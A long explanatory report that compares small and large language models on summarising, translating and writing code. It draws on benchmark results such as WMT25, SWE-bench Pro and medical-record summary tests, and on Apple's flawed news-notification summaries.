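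In OmniCSEval, the human summaries scored 39.1% for completeness and 81.6% for faithfulness, below the weakest small model on both. Two differences help reconcile this with the findings of Liu and colleagues. OmniCSEval's human summaries of conversations were mostly very short notes that annotators wrote for older datasets, and human summaries are a good benchmark only if they were written with care. OmniCSEval also counts anything absent from the source as unfaithful, whereas Liu and colleagues checked facts against outside knowledge, so they did not count correct background information as an error.

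Medical records are even harder to summarise. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built 1,268 fictional patients with records covering several visits, so that the right findings are known in advance. They tested ten models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on 200 of these patients. They scored summaries of whole records by F1, which combines the share of key findings a model reported with the share of its reported findings that were key. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.55, but still missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored lowest, at 0.39.

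Larger models did not always score higher here either. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.40, barely above Gemma. Seven physicians who summarised a subset of the records averaged 0.05, largely because the score rewards long lists of findings. A model can therefore score badly and still write a summary a doctor would find useful. No model in the test was small by the 15-billion-parameter threshold, but the best model scored 16 points above Gemma, so using a small one for this job would be risky.

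### How often models invent things

Published rates of invented content vary widely. *CARE* (2026), a proposal for a safety check on medical summaries, cites figures from 1–2% in controlled note-writing to 42% of summaries with at least one invented statement. Such variation can come largely from whether errors are counted per statement or per summary. Suppose a model gets 96% of its statements right, about the level of the better models in OmniCSEval, and its errors are independent. Only 4% of its statements will be wrong, but 18% of its five-statement summaries will contain an error, as will 59% of its 22-statement summaries, the average length in OmniCSEval.

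Very small models are more likely to write summaries with content the source doesn't support. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) counted such summaries from two Llama models. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced them for 64% of articles in one news dataset and 83% of chat conversations, compared with 17% and 30% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

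Above that size, the results are less clear. Vectara, which sells software for detecting invented content, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Its detector flagged summaries that the article did not support. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest share of flagged summaries, at 3.3%. The share was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest large model, and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Models invented more when articles were longer and more complex. Stronger models may do worse here partly because they draw conclusions that the detector counts as additions, but Vectara's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

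Another automatic judge, FaithJudge, gives a different order. According to *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly the same, at 6.3% and 6.7%, while GPT-4.1 had 11.9% and Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large open-weight model, had 20.7%. Size doesn't predict the ranking very well in either list.

Dalerci and colleagues measured faithfulness in a related task, answering questions from German official texts. Their large models averaged 0.81 out of 1, with scores from 0.77 to 0.83. The small ones averaged 0.61, with scores from 0.20 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.81 for Phi-4. So a small model can invent as little as a large one, but small models vary too much to assume that any given one will.

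In OmniCSEval, Zhou and colleagues call large models without reasoning mode the safest choice for anyone worried about invented facts. But in their results GPT-4o-mini, a small model, does better on this measure than four of the six large models in that group. A buyer who cares only about avoiding invented facts can therefore save money by using GPT-4o-mini.

### Apple's notification summaries

In late 2024 Apple offered iPhone owners a feature that condensed their notifications, including news alerts, into a few words. One summary under the BBC's name contained three items, two of them correct. The third read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", but Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, and reported that another summary had turned a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister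 into "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false claims, that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

Apple first promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, it switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in the January 2025 test version of iOS 18.3, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Summaries from other apps stayed but now appeared in italics. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* adds that Apple labelled the feature as a beta, warned users that it might make mistakes and let them turn it off from the lock screen. These changes removed summaries where errors did most damage and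 warned users about the rest, but they did not make the summaries more accurate. Apple later brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*.

The case consists of a handful of screenshots, with no count of how many summaries were right and no large model summarising the same alerts for comparison. Still, it is a counterexample to the rule that short texts are safe. A news alert is very short, but it leaves out most of its context, and a model that has to shorten it further may guess at what is missing. In OmniCSEval, models were also least faithful on everyday chat, the shortest setting and the one in which speakers leave the most unsaid. GPT-5 scored 93.1% on chat and 98.2% on meetings.

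Size alone does not explain Apple's trouble either. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, on 900 ambiguous social situations. In 15% of them, the model invented an association that the text did not support, usually along stereotyped lines. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did so in 6%. The investigation also found a bias in what the summaries left out. Across 200 news stories, Apple's model mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when that person was white and in over 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. A reader could not detect this bias by checking a single summary against its source.

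### When a small model is enough

A good small commercial model loses nothing measurable when it summarises conversations of a couple of hundred words. At around 1,000 words it drops perhaps one in seventeen of the key facts that the large model would have kept, and at 8,000 words or more it drops between one in eight and one in four. That is usually fine at any length for a digest that helps someone decide which calls to open. When the summary replaces the source, as with minutes that nobody will check against the recording, a small model is safe only for short conversations. The small model also has to be well chosen, which in practice rules out most of those with 1 to 3 billion parameters unless the summary is a sentence or two and an error would do little harm.

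It helps if the reader can open the original with one tap, and if the text includes the context needed to understand it. A support call usually includes that context, while a headline or a private joke between friends does not.

Omissions are hard to spot because the summary still reads well. A small model that has missed two thirds of a meeting will still produce a smooth paragraph in which nearly every statement is true, and a reviewer who checks each sentence against the transcript will pass it. One easily checked warning sign is a summary that stays about the same length when the source is ten times longer. A more reliable check is to list what the reader must know from the source, then look for each item in the summary.

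Software can check summaries for some omissions. Lin and Welch (2026) describe omission as the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records. Their system, *OmitEHR*, uses a detector trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The detector learns which sentences in the notes clinicians tend to carry over, then lists important ones missing from a new summary. For hospital admissions, the whole procedure cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Claude Fable 5.2's price for summarising a 3,000-word report falls within that range. The comparison is rough because hospital notes can be much longer than such a report, but checking a small model's summary for gaps may cost as much as having the large model write it.

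## Translation: common languages, rare languages and difficult texts

Translation fits the common advice better than summarisation does, as long as the language is common and the text is plain. Between English and widely used languages, a small general model scores about 7 points out of 100 below one of the best large models. For less-used languages, the gap is about 27 points. Small models trained specifically for translation close most of both gaps, although automatic scoring has overrated such models before.

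### How researchers score a translation

Suppose a help desk writes to a German customer, "Please return the old router within 14 days," and a model translates this as "Bitte senden Sie den alten Router innerhalb von 40 Tagen zurück." The German is fluent, but the customer now thinks she has 40 days instead of 14.

Human annotators score translations in two main ways. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark every error with a category and a severity, and a formula adds up the penalties, with 5 points for a major error such as a wrong deadline, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), they mark errors as major or minor and then give the whole passage a score from 0 to 100.

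Annotators are slow and expensive, so most published scores come from software. Older metrics, such as chrF, measure how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a human reference. A translation that differs from the reference only by a wrong number therefore gets an almost perfect chrF score, while a correct translation in different words scores badly. Newer metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are language models trained to predict human scores. Some versions estimate quality from the source and the translation alone. LLM judges follow written instructions much like those for human annotators, and GEMBA is a widely used set.

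*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four LLM judges with professional annotators on English–German and Chinese–English texts. The errors that two annotators marked overlapped with an F1 score of 0.51, while the score between a judge and an annotator was 0.39 to 0.44. For minor errors, the score fell to 0.33 between annotators and to 0.17 or less between a judge and an annotator. The judges also had trouble noticing when a translation was in the wrong language or the wrong variety of a language. A difference of a few points in a judge's score for a single passage is therefore mostly noise. Averaging over thousands of passages reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct for types of error that a judge always misses.

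### What human annotators changed at WMT25

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006. By 2025 good systems made so few mistakes on ordinary text that the organisers looked for harder material. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), they used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how badly systems would translate each candidate. They kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts, and removed any that were hard only because they were garbled.

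Sixty systems took part. Teams entered 36, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly general language models. An automatic ranking picked about 19 systems for each of 16 language pairs, and human annotators scored those, using ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for two.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in 10 of them it matched or beat the professional human translation. It ran in reasoning mode and wrote 16.4 million tokens, compared with 3.5 million for GPT-4.1. The organisers could not tell how much the mode contributed to its results.

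Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system built on a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. But human annotators placed it second into Czech and Russian, fifth into Icelandic and somewhere between eighth and twelfth into Japanese. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a neural metric and an LLM judge, and the automatic ranking used closely related tools, which probably explains why it placed higher there. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers circulated before the human results, had warned of a similar bias in favour of systems that use metrics to choose among their own drafts.

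The corrected result is still impressive for a model of that size. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best open system of up to 20 billion parameters in 10 language pairs. The table compares its ESA scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 12B, a small general-purpose model from Google.

| Translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT (7B, specialised) | Gemma 3 12B (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 87.2 | 76.8 |
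| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 92.2 | 74.8 |
| English to Italian | 79.4 | 78.7 | 53.6 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 16.5 |

Each language pair had its own annotators and texts, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Part of the Serbian gap may come from the alphabet. Gemma 3 12B wrote 22% of its words in Latin letters where the task asked for Cyrillic, which some annotators penalised heavily and others hardly at all. Still, the general small model trails by 14 points on the easiest row and 61 on Icelandic, while the specialised one is close on every row except Icelandic.

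A second specialised system, Algharb, is built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when translating into Chinese (88.4 to 83.8) and tied with it when translating into Ukrainian.

Specialised training has a drawback, which showed when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead. Shy-hunyuan-MT and Algharb both scored 3.2 out of 100, although the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. IRB-MT, which used prompting with an unmodified Gemma 3 12B, scored 51.9, and GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. Shy-hunyuan-MT did just as badly on Bhojpuri, scoring 1.7 against 59.6 for IRB-MT. No system scored well on Maasai. The best got 9.8 and the human translation got 9.6, but annotators agreed with each other so little that the scoring may also be at fault.

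The type of text also mattered. Speech was the hardest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best system into Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. The fiction score is limited evidence that the system translates fiction well, because the organisers had too few stories to select hard ones, and scoring by marking errors gives no credit for preserving an author's voice.

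Small models also had more trouble with whole documents. The organisers first asked each general model to translate a whole document and keep its paragraph breaks, and fell back on single paragraphs when that failed. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, compared with 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Large models varied too, with DeepSeek-V3 at 57%. Translating by paragraph loses context that some languages need. For example, if an English article reveals only in its first paragraph that a doctor is a woman, a German translator who sees only the fourth has to guess whether "the doctor" should be *Arzt* or *Ärztin*.

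### WMT26 and a "small" model with 218 billion parameters

WMT (2026) planned for people to score nearly every system submitted to its October 2026 edition and to compare rival translations directly. A year earlier, a metric had decided which systems people would score, which favoured systems trained on metrics. A separate WMT26 task tested how well models follow instructions in many languages, and its organisers titled their findings *Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots*, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

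Several developers have published scores on the WMT26 test texts, using LLM judges. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from Cohere. Kocmi also helps organise WMT, a conflict of interest that the report discloses. Despite its name, the model is large, with 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for each token, and no model in the published comparison has fewer than 15 billion parameters. It scored 83.6 on GEMBA with no reasoning mode. Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation, scored 76.5, so training for translation added about 7 points at the same size.

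Size predicted scores poorly among the general models in that comparison. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.5, while GLM 5.2, with 744 billion parameters, scored 76.5, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion, scored 67.1.

Cohere's training record also shows why rare languages are hard to improve. After the first round of training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the team kept only the difficult ones for later rounds. One of those rounds, which used an LLM judge's scores as the reward, improved accuracy in general but made translation worse in a few low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) because the judge was weak in them. The team needed another round of training to fix this.

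### Rare languages and knowledge-heavy texts

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, has the clearest measurements of how the gap between small and large models grows for rarer languages. The team scored more than thirty systems with its own method, TransRubric. Two LLM judges compare each translation with a reference, list its errors by type and severity, and score it from 0 to 100. The final score is the average of the two. The table also includes Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a large open-weight model without reasoning mode, because Claude Opus 5.5 ran with reasoning mode on.

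| | Gemma4-E4B | Hy-MT3-7B | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Small, general | Small, specialised | Large, general | Large, general |
| Reasoning mode | Off | Off | Off | On |
| English and the main languages | 88.3 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 |
| English and 64 lower-resource languages | 68.4 | 90.4 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| WMT26 test texts | 65.4 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
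| Knowledge-heavy Chinese–English texts | 74.2 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well on common and less common languages, while Gemma4-E4B scored 20 points lower on the less common ones. The gap between the two models therefore grew from about 7 points to about 27. Turning on reasoning mode for Gemma4-E4B narrowed the gap only to 25 points.

Hy-MT3-7B closed most of the gap, trailing Opus by under 2 points on the main languages and about 5 on the others. Tencent had trained its predecessor, Hy-MT2-7B, on 38 languages. That model scored 90.0 on the main languages but only 38.8 on the 64 others, far below the general Gemma4-E4B. When the team trained a model of the same size on those 64 languages, the score on them rose to 90.4, so the earlier model was limited by its training languages and not by its size. Outside the languages it was trained on, a specialised model can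 be much worse than an ordinary small one.

Specialised training helped less when translation required expert knowledge. Hy-MT3-7B nearly matched Kimi-K3.1-Pro on the main languages but trailed it by 8 points on long Chinese–English texts that call for such knowledge. The Tencent team says this is because larger models can store more facts.

These figures may favour Tencent's model, because Tencent also built the metric and used it to guide development, much as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained on metrics. However, a second judge, GEMBA running on an OpenAI model, gives similar gaps (6 and 25 points for Gemma4-E4B, 3 and 5 for Hy-MT3-7B), so the pattern does not depend on TransRubric alone. In Tencent's own check on 651 pairs of Chinese–English translations, TransRubric matched the experts' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with 55% for the average annotator, but the check included no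 rare language. For rare languages, the best support is the WMT25 result for Icelandic, where human scorers put the general small model 61 points behind.

Human reviewers have confirmed the value of specialised training in one narrow field, game translation. The Tencent team worked with the makers of *Honor of Kings* to train a larger model from the same family, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active), on game text. Reviewers gave its translations 89.6, against 88.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88.6 for GPT-5.5. It got in-game terms wrong in 0.08% of samples, against 0.54% for Gemini. Tencent and the game's makers designed the test themselves, so the advantage is probably smaller on other texts.

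In the same tables, all ten general models that the Tencent team tested with and without reasoning mode scored higher on average with it, according to both judges. This complicates the earlier finding, from nine language pairs, that models translate better without it. Newer models may reason about translation more usefully. Reasoning mode typically took from several times to more than ten times the computation, and it raised Gemma4-E4B's score by less than 2 points, so it is a poor way to improve that small model's translations.

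### Choosing the best of many drafts

A small model can randomly sample many translations of the same sentence, and a second model can pick the best one. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, using Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, up to 1,024 drafts, and a quality estimator with half a billion parameters to choose among them. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators gave Error Span Annotation (ESA) scores to 50 passages per model, rating both a single draft and the best of 1,024.

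| Parameters | One draft | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference scored 73.5. With one draft each, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25 points below the 72-billion one. The best of 1,024 drafts from the small model came within 2 points of a single draft from the large one. The sample was only fifty passages, and the 3-billion model apparently beat the 7-billion one on a single draft, but gains of 10 to 23 points for the three smaller models are too large to be chance.

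Generating 1,024 drafts of every sentence is impractical, but with about eight drafts the 14-billion-parameter model matched a single draft from the 72-billion-parameter model on several automatic metrics. It used slightly less computation and a fraction of the memory. Tan and colleagues found, though, that running the larger model was generally a better use of the same computation when there was enough memory for it.

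The method depends on the program that picks the draft, and in Icelandic that program failed. The smaller models mixed in words from other languages, including Chinese, yet their neural metric scores rose steadily with the number of drafts. String-matching scores, which penalise foreign words, fell for every model except the largest. The method works in languages where the small model was already passable, but it can make translations worse in others. Better selection may help a little. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that comparing candidates directly with each other agreed with human judgement much better than the standard approach of scoring each one separately.

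### Shrinking a small model further

A developer can also make a model cheaper to run through quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Other methods remove parts of the model. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on Gemma 3 12B, which takes up 22.7 gibibytes (GiB) on disk. Thirteen teams entered the task, and the organisers ran every system on one Nvidia H100 chip.

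Quantisation barely reduced translation quality. The best 4-bit versions took up 6.0 to 6.6 GiB, about a quarter of the original size. On CometKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation, one of them scored 56.1 from Czech to German, against 56.3 for the full model.

More drastic changes to the model's weights severely reduced its quality. A version that replaced the weights with much simpler approximations shrank to 2.3 GiB and scored 27.9. Another team broke the weights into smaller factors, but the resulting model scored 31.5 and still took up 11.8 GiB, nearly twice the size of the good 4-bit versions. Retraining afterwards did not restore the lost quality.

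All of these scores come from automatic metrics, and one result gives reason to doubt them. After a team removed a quarter of the units in one type of layer, the model's Egyptian Arabic translations scored 9 points higher than the full model's on CometKiwi but slightly worse on MetricX. The automatic ranking had failed on Egyptian Arabic the year before.

Compression can make a model much faster, but only with software that takes advantage of it. An 8-bit version from a Microsoft team produced about 5,600 characters a second, compared with 735 for the original. Another 8-bit version, run on a widely used but unoptimised library, produced only 393. Adding best-of-four selection to the Microsoft team's 4-bit version raised its CometKiwi score by 1 to 2 points but cut its speed by more than half.

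Switching to a newer model may help more than either technique. A compressed Gemma 4 12B, at 9.6 GiB, beat the uncompressed Gemma 3 12B in all three language pairs, including by 7 points in Egyptian Arabic. Compressed to 4 bits, Hy-MT3-7B stayed within 0.6 points of its original score on every benchmark the Tencent team ran. The 1.8-billion-parameter version lost up to 2.6 points, so compression hurts the smallest models more.

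### Which model for which translation

Any decent small model can translate a pizza invitation for a German friend, including a general one already on the phone. The text is short, the language is common, and a mistake would at worst confuse the friend. A general small model also makes sense when translation is one of several steps, such as sorting customer emails and then translating the urgent ones.

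A small specialised model is the sensible default for steady volumes of ordinary text, such as product pages, help articles and support messages, in a language its developers trained it on. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters needs under 4 gigabytes for its weights, which a laptop can hold. The user should first check the developers' list of languages. Hy-MT3 covers 102, including Icelandic and Scottish Gaelic but not Faroese, so a warranty card in Faroese needs a large model. A native speaker should also check regional varieties, because a fluent translation into the wrong kind of Arabic can score well on a metric and still be useless to a reader in Cairo.

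A large model is also worth its price for texts that require subject knowledge, such as patents and scientific papers, and for long documents where names and pronouns refer back many paragraphs. For speech, the money is better spent on correcting the transcript first, because even the best systems make mistakes when the transcript is bad.

When an error could injure someone or void a contract, having someone who reads both languages check the translation matters more than the choice of model. By TransRubric's count, even Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, which beat much larger models with their reasoning mode off, made at least one mistranslation in 32% of real-world samples and left out or added something in 5.5%. Most of those errors would be harmless in a product review, but a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet could harm a patient. At WMT25, professional translators ranked above every model for Icelandic,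 Estonian and Japanese, and led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points into Icelandic. A publisher that needs a medicine leaflet in Icelandic should start with a professional translator.

A company that translates a mixture of texts can use a router to send the large model only the texts that model is likely to translate much better than a smaller one.

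## Writing code: from one function to a whole repository

Much code writing no longer needs a large model, although the common advice still reserves it for one. A good small model can usually write a short, self-contained function, and a quick run shows whether the function works. At fixing bugs in real software projects, cheap commercial models have trailed full-size models of the same period by only a few points, although the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of everything else. The case for a large model is strongest on jobs that would take a person hours. Tests narrow the gap between small and large models, but they miss some of the most important faults.

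### Five sizes of coding job

The table orders five coding jobs by how much of a program each involves. A repository holds all the files in a software project, often thousands.

| Job | Example | What the model must take in | Dependent decisions | Chances to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a line | Finish a line that picks the weekend dates out of a list | The code around the cursor | Almost none | The programmer sees the suggestion at once and can ignore it |
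| Writing one function | Return the dates in a list that fall on a weekend | One description | Two or three | Running it on known dates |
| Solving a contest problem | Find the fewest platforms a station needs for 200,000 trains, in under a second | A page of rules | Several, all resting on the choice of method | A few sample cases |
| Fixing a bug in a repository | Customers in Lisbon get invoices dated a day early | The few files that matter, once the model has found them | A dozen or more | The project's own tests, if they cover dates |
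| Working for hours as an agent | Move the billing system to a new payment provider | The repository and the record of the agent's own work | Hundreds | Error messages and tests after every change |

The contest problem is harder than the function because the obvious method, comparing every pair of trains, takes about 20 billion comparisons and is far too slow. The model has to find a faster method, which starts by sorting the arrival and departure times. If it picks the wrong method, the rest of its code is useless.

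In the first three jobs, the prompt contains everything the model needs. In the Lisbon bug, the model has to search the repository, and it may change the invoice template when the fault is in a time-zone setting elsewhere. An agent has to make the most decisions, but it also gets the most feedback, because it can run its code, read the error and try again. The gap between smaller and larger models therefore doesn't have to widen steadily as the job gets bigger. It depends on whether the model gets enough opportunities to correct the additional mistakes it could make.

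### Single functions

*Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (Hasan, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight coding models on HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python functions described earlier, and on four similar benchmarks. The models dated from 2022 to 2024 and had 0.4 to 10 billion parameters. Each ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The researchers reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes the tests. If four of the ten programs work, pass@1 is 40% and pass@5 is about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Pass@1 applies to a programmer who takes the first answer, and pass@5 to one who can test five programs and keep any that pass.

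Models with more than 3 billion parameters were generally the most accurate, but several smaller ones were competitive. A 10% improvement sometimes required nearly four times as much memory. The models did somewhat better in Python, Java and PHP than in Go, C++ and Ruby, but the differences were not statistically significant. All 20 were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the scores probably understate what a current small model can do.

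Open and commercial models have since largely solved HumanEval, a single-function benchmark, according to RedMonk's *Open and Closed*, an industry analyst firm's May 2026 review of published scores. Granite 4.1, with 30 billion parameters, matched the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from two years earlier. Granite 4.1 is twice the 15-billion limit for a small model, but smaller models have improved quickly too. On a test of school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 15% in 2023 and an 8-billion-parameter Granite scored 93% in 2026.

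A benchmark that nearly every model passes can't measure the gap between smaller and larger models. Two models that score 96% and 98% on HumanEval may still differ widely on a function with awkward requirements. The best evidence for this comes from a study that gave the same models both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

### The same models on seven coding tasks

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on seven kinds of coding work, from describing a function to finding security holes. Every task involved short pieces of code rather than whole repositories.

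One task was to translate programs between Python and Java. Some of the programs came from PolyHumanEval, which is built on HumanEval, and others from HackerRank, a site for programming exercises. GPT-5 scored 99.0% on the PolyHumanEval programs and 97.1% on the HackerRank ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.7% and 29.1%, so its gap to GPT-5 grew from 23 points to 68. Gemma 3 27B fell from 90.2% to 46.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that models had seen more problems in the HumanEval style during training. A buyer who looked only at the PolyHumanEval scores could conclude that Gemma 3 27B translates code nearly as well as GPT-5.

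Of the 26 models, 25 scored higher at describing code than at writing it. The median score was about 87% for explaining in one sentence what a function does, compared with 63% for writing programs. According to the paper, description scores were often between 95% and 99%, but only four models reached 95% overall: GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

However, the two scores measure different things. The writing score is the share of programs that pass their tests. For describing, GPT-4o marked each sentence from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the mark by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20%. The original programmers' descriptions averaged 44.6%, mostly because programmers keep them short. The scoring program also read only the first sentence of each answer, which is probably why o3-mini got 23.0% for describing Python and about 86% for most other languages. It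 was the only one of the 26 models that scored higher for writing than for describing.

Describing code may be easier than writing it, but the performance gap between smaller and larger models is not reliably narrower for describing. The table compares two pairs of models from the same families.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gap | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
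| Describing a function | 64.2% | 74.5% | 10 | 85.2% | 96.5% | 11 |
| Writing a program | 31.8% | 48.7% | 17 | 50.9% | 59.5% | 9 |
| Translating Python and Java | 49.6% | 67.7% | 18 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 7 |
| Predicting a program's input or output | 28.8% | 41.5% | 13 | 46.1% | 60.1% | 14 |
| Writing tests | 46.0% | 66.3% | 20 | 44.6% | 73.2% | 29 |
| Spotting a security flaw | 54.5% | 57.2% | 3 | 61.2% | 47.7% | −14 |

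Claude 3.5 Haiku trails the larger Claude model by slightly more on describing functions than on writing programs. With these two models, someone would gain nothing by sending documentation to the small one and programming to the large one on the grounds that documentation is easier. But a weak description usually does less harm than a broken program, which is one reason to favour small models for documentation.

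The gap in both pairs is widest on writing tests, which is scored by coverage, the share of the code that the model's tests run. This gap matters because tests make a small model's programs safe to use, and that check is weak if the small model also writes the tests.

A reasoning mode can make up for a model's smaller size on self-contained problems. The writing task used exercises similar to contest problems, taken from HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a cheap model with a reasoning mode, came second of the 26 with 79.9%, behind GPT-5 (89.9%) and ahead of the full-size GPT-4.1 (76.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (74.0%).

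TREAT contains much less evidence about repairing code. Its only repair task gives a model a web page with a visual fault and the page's code. Almost every model's repaired code compiled more than 95% of the time, but the lines the models changed overlapped by less than 50% with those in the reference repair. Other changes can also be valid repairs, so the overlap understates success. Still, the result fits a common experience with larger programs, where a model's code runs but changes the wrong thing.

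### Bugs in real repositories

SWE-bench is the best-known test of repository work. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and the project's code from that time. The model edits the files, and a program checks the result by running tests that the project's own fix passes.

The version researchers used most, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 Python tasks, and scores on it are close to the maximum. In RedMonk's review, most of the major models released from February 2026 score 73% to 81%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores about 88%. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark because models had seen some of its problems in training. Some of the tests also check details that the task description leaves out. For example, a task might ask for a clearer error message while the test expects one exact wording. A model that remembers the real fix can then pass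 where one that solves the problem afresh may fail. This probably exaggerates the gap between large and small models, since models with more parameters can remember more of their training data.

Developers have moved to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made by the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including 276 from the private code of start-ups. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on their code. They cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

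Early results showed a surprisingly small gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* ran every model in the same agent software with a limit of 250 turns. Sonnet fixed 43.7% of the bugs and Haiku fixed 39.5%. With about 730 tasks, that difference is only slightly larger than chance would produce. Haiku also beat GPT-5 (36.3%) and did far better than gpt-oss-120b (16.2%), an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. A "small" commercial model is evidently one with a lower price, and the label is a poor guide to how it compares with open-weight models of known size.

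Later scores come from developers, who each choose their own agent software and settings. The table combines scores that the software vendor Morph collected in autumn 2026 with earlier ones from the leaderboard AI Stats.

| Model | Kind | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Leading commercial | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Leading commercial | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Large commercial | 67.7% |
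| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Best open-weight | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Large open-weight | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Large commercial | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (March 2026) | Cheap commercial | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (March 2026) | Cheapest commercial | 52.4% |

GPT-5.4 Nano, the cheapest model in its family, came within about 3 points of the flagship that OpenAI had released three months earlier. It also matched Claude Opus 4.5, which AI Stats lists at 52%. Opus 5.5 now leads Nano by 37 points, but that gap reflects at least half a year of progress as well as size, and newer cheap models have presumably improved too. The lead over other large models is more informative. The share of bugs Opus 5.5 fixes is about 27 points higher than that of the best open-weight model from the same season.

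Part of that lead may come from the software around the model. Scale AI runs models through the same software, and the highest score on its leaderboard was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, when Morph checked it in September. The leaderboard had only 25 entries, so the difference from 89.9% also reflects which models Scale had tested.

The strongest models now score nearly 90% on SWE-bench Pro and are approaching its ceiling, though it is still useful for comparing other models. Harder tests, such as FrontierCode 2.0, leave the strongest models plenty of room to improve.

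None of these models is an open-weight model with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The best guide to open-weight models that small is the comparison by Suvarna and colleagues on terminal tasks, where a 9-billion-parameter model trailed GLM-5.2 by about 18 points. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 5.5 by 28 points on SWE-bench Pro, so a 9-billion-parameter model probably trails the best available model by much more than 18 points on repository work.

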